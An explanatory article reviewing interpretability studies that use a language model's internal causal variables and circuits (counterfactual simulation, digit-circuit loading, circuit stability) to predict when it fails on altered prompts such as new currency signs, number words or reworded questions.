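The open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answers 96 percent of questions such as whether an item priced at $5 costs between $3 and $8. Its accuracy falls to 91 percent when £ signs replace the dollar signs and to 80 percent when the question contains typos. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to use the model's activations to predict which of these altered questions it would get wrong. They expected the best predictors to be the variables that the model uses when it answers unaltered questions correctly.

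### Two checks on a price

The method starts from an algorithm that the model might be using. For the price questions, this algorithm came from earlier research. It checks whether the price is above the lower bound (P) and whether the price is below the upper bound (Q), and returns yes if both are true.

To find P and Q in the activations, Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method that Sasaki and colleagues applied to quantities with units. It relies on interchange interventions, which run the model on a base question and replace the part of its activations that encodes a variable with the same part from another question:

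h′ = (I − UᵀU) h_base + UᵀU h_new

The rows of U are unit vectors at right angles to each other. UᵀU keeps the part of an activation vector that lies along these directions, and I − UᵀU keeps the rest. If P occupies a single direction u, the formula becomes h′ = h_base + (u · h_new − u · h_base) u, which is the edit that changed the Sudoku network's moves.

The search learns U, whereas the Sudoku researchers got their directions from probes. The search takes pairs of questions that the model answered correctly and works out what the algorithm would answer if P came from one question and Q from the other. It then adjusts U so that the model gives that answer as often as possible. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best places were layers 8 to 10 for P and layers 11 and 12 for Q, both at the item's price.

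Once they have located the variables, the researchers can check whether a new question sets them in the usual way. They call this counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model answers yes to the first question in this table:

| Question | P | Q | Model's answer | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: £5, between £3 and £8 | true | true | yes | |
| Old: $6, between $9 and $12 | false | true | no | yes, with P from the new question |
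| Old: $7, between $2 and $4 | true | false | no | yes, with Q from the new question |

If the model reached its answer by the proposed algorithm, it must have set both P and Q to true. Inserting its activations for P into the second question should change the answer to that question from no to yes, and inserting its activations for Q into the third should do the same. P must be true in any old question used to test Q, because the model seems to skip checking Q when P is false.

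Repeating this with k old questions gives a score for the new question x:

S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ M(bᵢ with V taken from x) = aᵢ ]

Here V is the variable, bᵢ is an old question, and aᵢ is the answer that the algorithm gives to bᵢ once V has its new value. The bracket is 1 if the model M gives that answer and 0 otherwise. If the £ signs have left P somewhere between true and false, the result will depend on the rest of each old question, and the score will fall.

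A high score indicates that the variable determines the answer, but the variable could still have the wrong value. For example, if a model had stored the wrong country for a city, it would pass that country on in every swap, and counterfactual simulation would rate the wrong answer as trustworthy.

### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks and changed each task in two ways:

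| Task | Causal variable | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Result of each check | £ signs (96 to 91%); typos (96 to 80%) |
| Which of two names is not repeated? | Position of the repeated name | Chinese names (98 to 83%); new wording (98 to 71%) |
| Which country is a city in? | The country | Prompt in another language (90 to 86%); unusual examples (90 to 78%) |
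| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Position of the chosen option | New labels for the options (65 to 60%); a misleading extra option (65 to 55%) |
| Which book is a passage from, under orders not to discuss Harry Potter? | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97 to 96%); new wording (97 to 92%) |

They compared counterfactual simulation with two older kinds of predictor. A confidence score is the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on ordinary questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, usually from the activations at the prompt's last token. They used none of the changed questions to train the probe or to locate the causal variables.

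The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counterfactual simulation had the best AUC-ROC in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average was 13.84 percent higher than that of the earlier baselines.

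The margin varied widely. With £ signs, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, while the best confidence score was 0.631 and the last-token probe scored 0.627, down from 0.955 on ordinary price questions. With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and confidence at most 0.767. But for city questions in another language the two were close, at 0.939 and 0.908, and for the reworded Harry Potter questions the difference (0.772 and 0.739) was smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

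Another experiment on cities shows when confidence predicts errors less well. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city in another country. With two Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89 percent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With two examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best confidence score to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Presumably the examples made the model more likely to repeat "Suriname" with some confidence. Huang and colleagues chose changes that lowered accuracy, so counterfactual simulation's average advantage over confidence might be smaller for changes chosen at random.

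### Why mixed subjects are harder

Counterfactual simulation had little advantage on MMLU, and on ordinary MMLU questions it scored lower than confidence (0.785 against 0.810). MMLU covers subjects as different as international law and abstract algebra, whose questions have almost nothing in common except their format. The only algorithm that Huang and colleagues could propose for all of them was one that works out which option to choose and then outputs its label. This covers only the last step of answering and leaves out the legal or mathematical reasoning, where many of the errors presumably arise, so a model that has wrongly chosen option C will still reliably output C.

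The method did better, 0.810 compared with 0.770, when the researchers added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". This change interferes with choosing an option, the step the algorithm describes. An incomplete algorithm can therefore help when a change disrupts the part it covers, but someone has to know the task well enough to write the algorithm down. On the price and name tasks, anyone who can do that can also compute the right answer with a few lines of code and has no practical need for a prediction, so those tasks are useful mainly for testing the method.

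### The same sum in digits and in words

The Claude 3.5 Haiku study found addition features active in many contexts but did not establish how a model detects that a problem calls for addition. One way to test that step is to write the same sum in words. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 open models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. They used 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 =") and English, Spanish and Italian words.

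Median accuracy was 87.4 percent for digits, 36.4 percent for English, 17.9 percent for Spanish and 6.8 percent for Italian. To see whether the models used the same components in each format, the researchers compared every problem x with a version x′ in which all the signs were reversed, such as "44 − 22 =". They measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer to x over its own answer to x′, and rescaled this preference M to be 1 on x and 0 on x′. Each MLP unit i at the end of the prompt then received the score

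attribᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the unit's activation and the derivative is taken on x′. This estimates how far the preference would move towards the original answer if the unit took its value from the original problem. The method needs no correct answers, since it uses only the model's own. It also gives a score of zero to any unit that responds only to the numbers, because the numbers are the same in both versions.

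The 1 percent of units with the highest average scores on digit problems form the digit circuit D. If W is the circuit found in the same way for sums in words, then

overlap = |D ∩ W| / |D ∪ W|

and the loading of a single problem is the sum of its scores attribᵢ over all the units in D. Overlap describes a model and a format, while loading describes one problem.

The average overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages rank in the same order by accuracy. An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of this size would share 1 percent.

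Across the 13 models, overlap correlated with accuracy at 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation for Italian, 0.47, was not statistically significant. With so few models, these figures are too imprecise to show that overlap matters more in one language than another. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and from −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. More capable models may also have more overlap and be better at arithmetic in words without one causing the other.

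### An unused circuit and a used one

The predictions for individual problems avoid this difficulty because they compare problems within one model. The problems a model solved tended to have a higher loading on its digit circuit. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

When a model barely used its digit circuit, it almost always got the problem wrong, but when it used the circuit strongly, it was more likely to be right and still often failed. It could, for instance, read "forty-four" as 45 and then add correctly. Low accuracy explains part of this asymmetry, since a typical model failed 93 percent of the Italian problems overall. The link between weak circuit use and failure is more informative in English, where a typical model solved over a third of the problems.

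De Varda and colleagues tested whether the digit circuit affects the answer by running the models on the reversed problems with the circuit's units set to their activations from the original problems. This shifted the models' preference towards the original answer more on problems they could solve than on problems they couldn't. The correlation between the size of the shift and whether the model could solve the problem was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random units.

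They also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from any of the four formats predicted success in the other three, as long as they located it on samples in which the model solved 80 percent of the problems. A digit circuit based only on problems the model got wrong had almost no predictive value.

The same model provided a comparison with simpler predictors. One was the entropy of the next-token distribution just before the answer,

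H = −Σ p log p

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In English, entropy accounted for 11.9 percent of the variation in correctness and loading for 11.0 percent. Entropy was clearly better in Spanish (20.4 compared with 5.3 percent) and Italian (11.1 compared with 6.0). Loading did at least as well as two probes trained on digit problems, and it contributed some information that none of the other measures contained. But someone who could use only one predictor would do better with entropy, which requires a single run of the model and no analysis of its units.

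### Circuits that change within a task

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares circuits within a task rather than comparing formats. A model that has learned one procedure for addition should use much the same components for short and long numbers. If it has a separate method for each length, it will eventually encounter a length it has no method for.

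In Sun's framework, a circuit assigns a number to every connection e between two components:

c(e) = E[ L(M without e) − L(M) ]

Sun scores each connection e in a model by c(e), the average change in a performance measure L when the researcher removes that connection. Sun then splits a task into subtasks, ranks the connections by c(e) in each one, and calculates the correlation between the rankings for each pair of subtasks. The average of these correlations is the model's circuit stability for that split. A model is ε-circuit stable if its circuit stability exceeds a chosen number ε for every split in a given collection.

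The first case study tested Gemma-2-2B on additions of numbers with one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. With a correlation threshold of 0.6, the circuits fell into roughly five groups. Additions whose first number was longer used different circuits from those whose second number was longer. For some pairs of lengths, swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percent. But the grouping depended on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 combinations formed a single group, and the number of groups rose steeply just above 0.6.

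Sun takes the difference between "long plus short" and "short plus long" as a sign that the model doesn't use the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. The accuracy gap supports this. The circuits alone would be weaker evidence, because the same procedure could use different connections when the digits move to different places in the prompt. Sun acknowledges that different circuits can implement the same algorithm but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better.

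In the second case study, Phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses do not change the value, so "not (True)" equals "not True". The model still used different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and adding parentheses lowered its accuracy by 40 percent. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The model again used different circuits with and without parentheses, but its accuracy did not drop substantially.

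A change of circuit can therefore be a sign of likely errors in one task and appropriate in another, and the researcher has to know the task well enough to tell which. Sun also measured circuits and accuracy on the same kinds of problem, so the results explain a pattern of errors better than they predict errors on untested inputs.

The third case study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on whether statements about sport were plausible, such as a claim that a footballer scored a touchdown. Writing out the reasoning first made both models more accurate and made the circuits from five random portions of the questions more alike. Because random portions contain the same kinds of question, the similarity between their circuits measures how much the circuit estimates vary between samples, as Sun concedes, and not whether the model uses one method for different subtasks. Written reasoning might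 also make the circuits more alike because, if the text already contains the conclusion, the model's last step is to copy it, whatever the question was about.

### New words for an old mechanism

A mechanism found using familiar words might fail on words the model learned later. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) tested this with number agreement, the rule that "dog" goes with "is" and "dogs" with "are". These nouns and verbs usually appear together in training text, so correct agreement could come from memorised word pairs. To avoid this, the researchers taught two new nouns to the 2- and 4-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images.

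One of the new nouns appeared with pictures of one imaginary creature and the other with pictures of two. The captions were otherwise identical, and the new nouns were single tokens with no visible "s", so only the pictures showed which noun was plural. Training changed only the vectors for these two tokens. The model then had to choose the verb that agreed with the new noun, sometimes with up to three nouns of the opposite number between them. The 2-billion-parameter version chose correctly 74.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. It did somewhat worse after training with pictures of another creature (67.4 percent) or of pink blobs (69.5 percent). It did better with real nouns throughout.

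Before teaching the model the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra used four methods, including distributed alignment search, to find activations that control agreement for real nouns. Intervening on the same activations generally shifted the model's choice of verb form for the new nouns. The interventions worked about equally well for nouns learned from pictures and for nouns learned from sentences whose verbs showed whether the noun was singular or plural.

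This is good evidence that the agreement mechanism does not depend on remembered pairs of nouns and verbs, but the training method made the result more likely. Because every other weight was frozen, the model could only process the new nouns with mechanisms it already had. Qwen3-VL also uses the same vector to read a word and to predict it, so learning to predict the new noun after a picture of two creatures would push its vector towards those of other plural nouns, and the model would then read it as a plural. The vectors did move in that direction. A model with separate vectors for reading and predicting might not show the same transfer. The experiment also compares averages over many sentences and does not test whether the model's errors can be predicted in individual sentences.

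### Which correct answers survive a change

The research described so far concerns fairly simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, proposes a competition on mathematical olympiad problems. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for AI systems. Entrants in the proposed competition receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

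The organisers plan to use 180 problems and at least eight of the best models from AIMO. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the problem's numbers, so the organisers can generate new versions with known answers. In two selected examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100 to 60 percent after rewording, and Gemini-3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60 to 30 percent after the organisers added typos.

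The only results so far are for two simple methods, which the organisers tested on a model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted robustness with 58.4 percent accuracy, and a classifier that used the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning reached 69.2 percent. Chance is 50 percent. Both figures vary by 7 to 10 points between test samples, so it is uncertain which method is better. The organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026.

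The AIMO Interpretability Challenge aims, according to its website, to find out which AI "truly understands the problem", but its labels record only whether a correct answer survives certain changes. The rules also let entrants use output probabilities, so an entry could win without analysing the model's internals.

### Does a predictor have to be causal?

Huang and colleagues make the most direct comparison by training the same kind of correctness probe on different parts of the activations. In the price, name and city tasks, the causal variable is not at the prompt's last token. Across the six changed versions of these tasks, their published scores average 0.81 for probes on the causal variable, 0.70 for probes on the last token, and 0.68 for probes on background activations that the algorithm does not use. On ordinary questions, the last-token probe matched the causal-variable probe for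 prices and cities.

This makes sense if many signals correlate with errors only under particular conditions. For example, a background signal might reflect the length of a price, and long prices might be harder in the usual format. With new currency signs, the errors could have another cause, and the signal would no longer help predict them. But if the model's answer depends on P, anything that corrupts P will affect the answer in any format.

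Huang and colleagues found that a variable can have a causal role in the answer without being useful for predicting errors. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether it answers correctly or not. The useful variables are those the model sometimes computes incorrectly. A variable can also predict errors without having a causal role, as the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule without implementing it had suggested. On the reworded name questions, a probe on background activations scored 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the causal variable.

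### Internal measures and confidence

The evidence on confidence is mixed:

| Research | Best internal measure tested | Compared with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, changed prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Usually better; similar or worse on some tasks |
| De Varda and colleagues, sums in words | Loading on the digit circuit | Similar in English; worse in Spanish and Italian |
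| Štefánik and colleagues, olympiad problems | Probe on the last token | Worse in a small first test |

These results are compatible because the researchers used different internal measures and forms of confidence. Huang and colleagues mostly averaged log-probabilities over the words of an answer. This works poorly when the model can phrase its answer in many ways, as on the price task, where it often explains itself before it says yes or no. De Varda and colleagues measured entropy at one point, just before a short numerical answer. Nobody has tested counterfactual simulation against entropy on the same questions.

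Confidence should also predict errors well when an unfamiliar input lowers a model's confidence, as Italian number words apparently do, but poorly when the input leads to a confident wrong answer, as the examples from Suriname may have done. Internal checks would be most valuable in the second case. They take more work, because counterfactual simulation requires finding the variables and then running the model for every old question in the comparison. A practical system could check confidence first and use internal checks only for confident answers to important questions, although none of these researchers tested that combination.

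### Predicting errors without finding a principle

Successfully predicting a model's errors does not show whether it relies on a general principle or on a bag of heuristics. Suppose Llama-3-8B-Instruct compares prices with many narrow detectors, like the heuristic neurons in the arithmetic studies. Their combined output could still form a well-defined variable P that determines the answer. Researchers would find P with interchange interventions, and could use counterfactual simulation to detect when a £ sign disrupted it. They would predict errors just as well as if the model had an exact way to compare any two numbers.

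The same applies to sums written in words. A high loading means the model used units that also help it with digits, but de Varda and colleagues say they do not know what procedure these units carry out. If the units hold rules for numbers up to 999, they could work equally well in all four formats and still fail on seven-digit numbers in each.

Conversely, a model can have a general procedure and still fail because the input doesn't reach that procedure in the right form. The taxi network had a nearly complete map but sometimes lost track of its position, which is why the accuracy of position decoding on ordinary rides did little to predict its performance on difficult ones. This distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but it matters for judging how far the model's competence extends beyond the changes researchers have tried.

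Testing that requires inputs outside the range the researchers used to find the mechanism. Huang and colleagues varied the currency signs and the spelling in the price task, but every number was between 0 and 20. They could test whether the variables they found, P and Q, also control the model's answers about prices in the thousands. If they did, and the model usually answered correctly, that would be evidence for a general comparison rather than detectors for small numbers. If P and Q no longer controlled the answers but accuracy stayed high, the model would probably have a separate mechanism for large prices.
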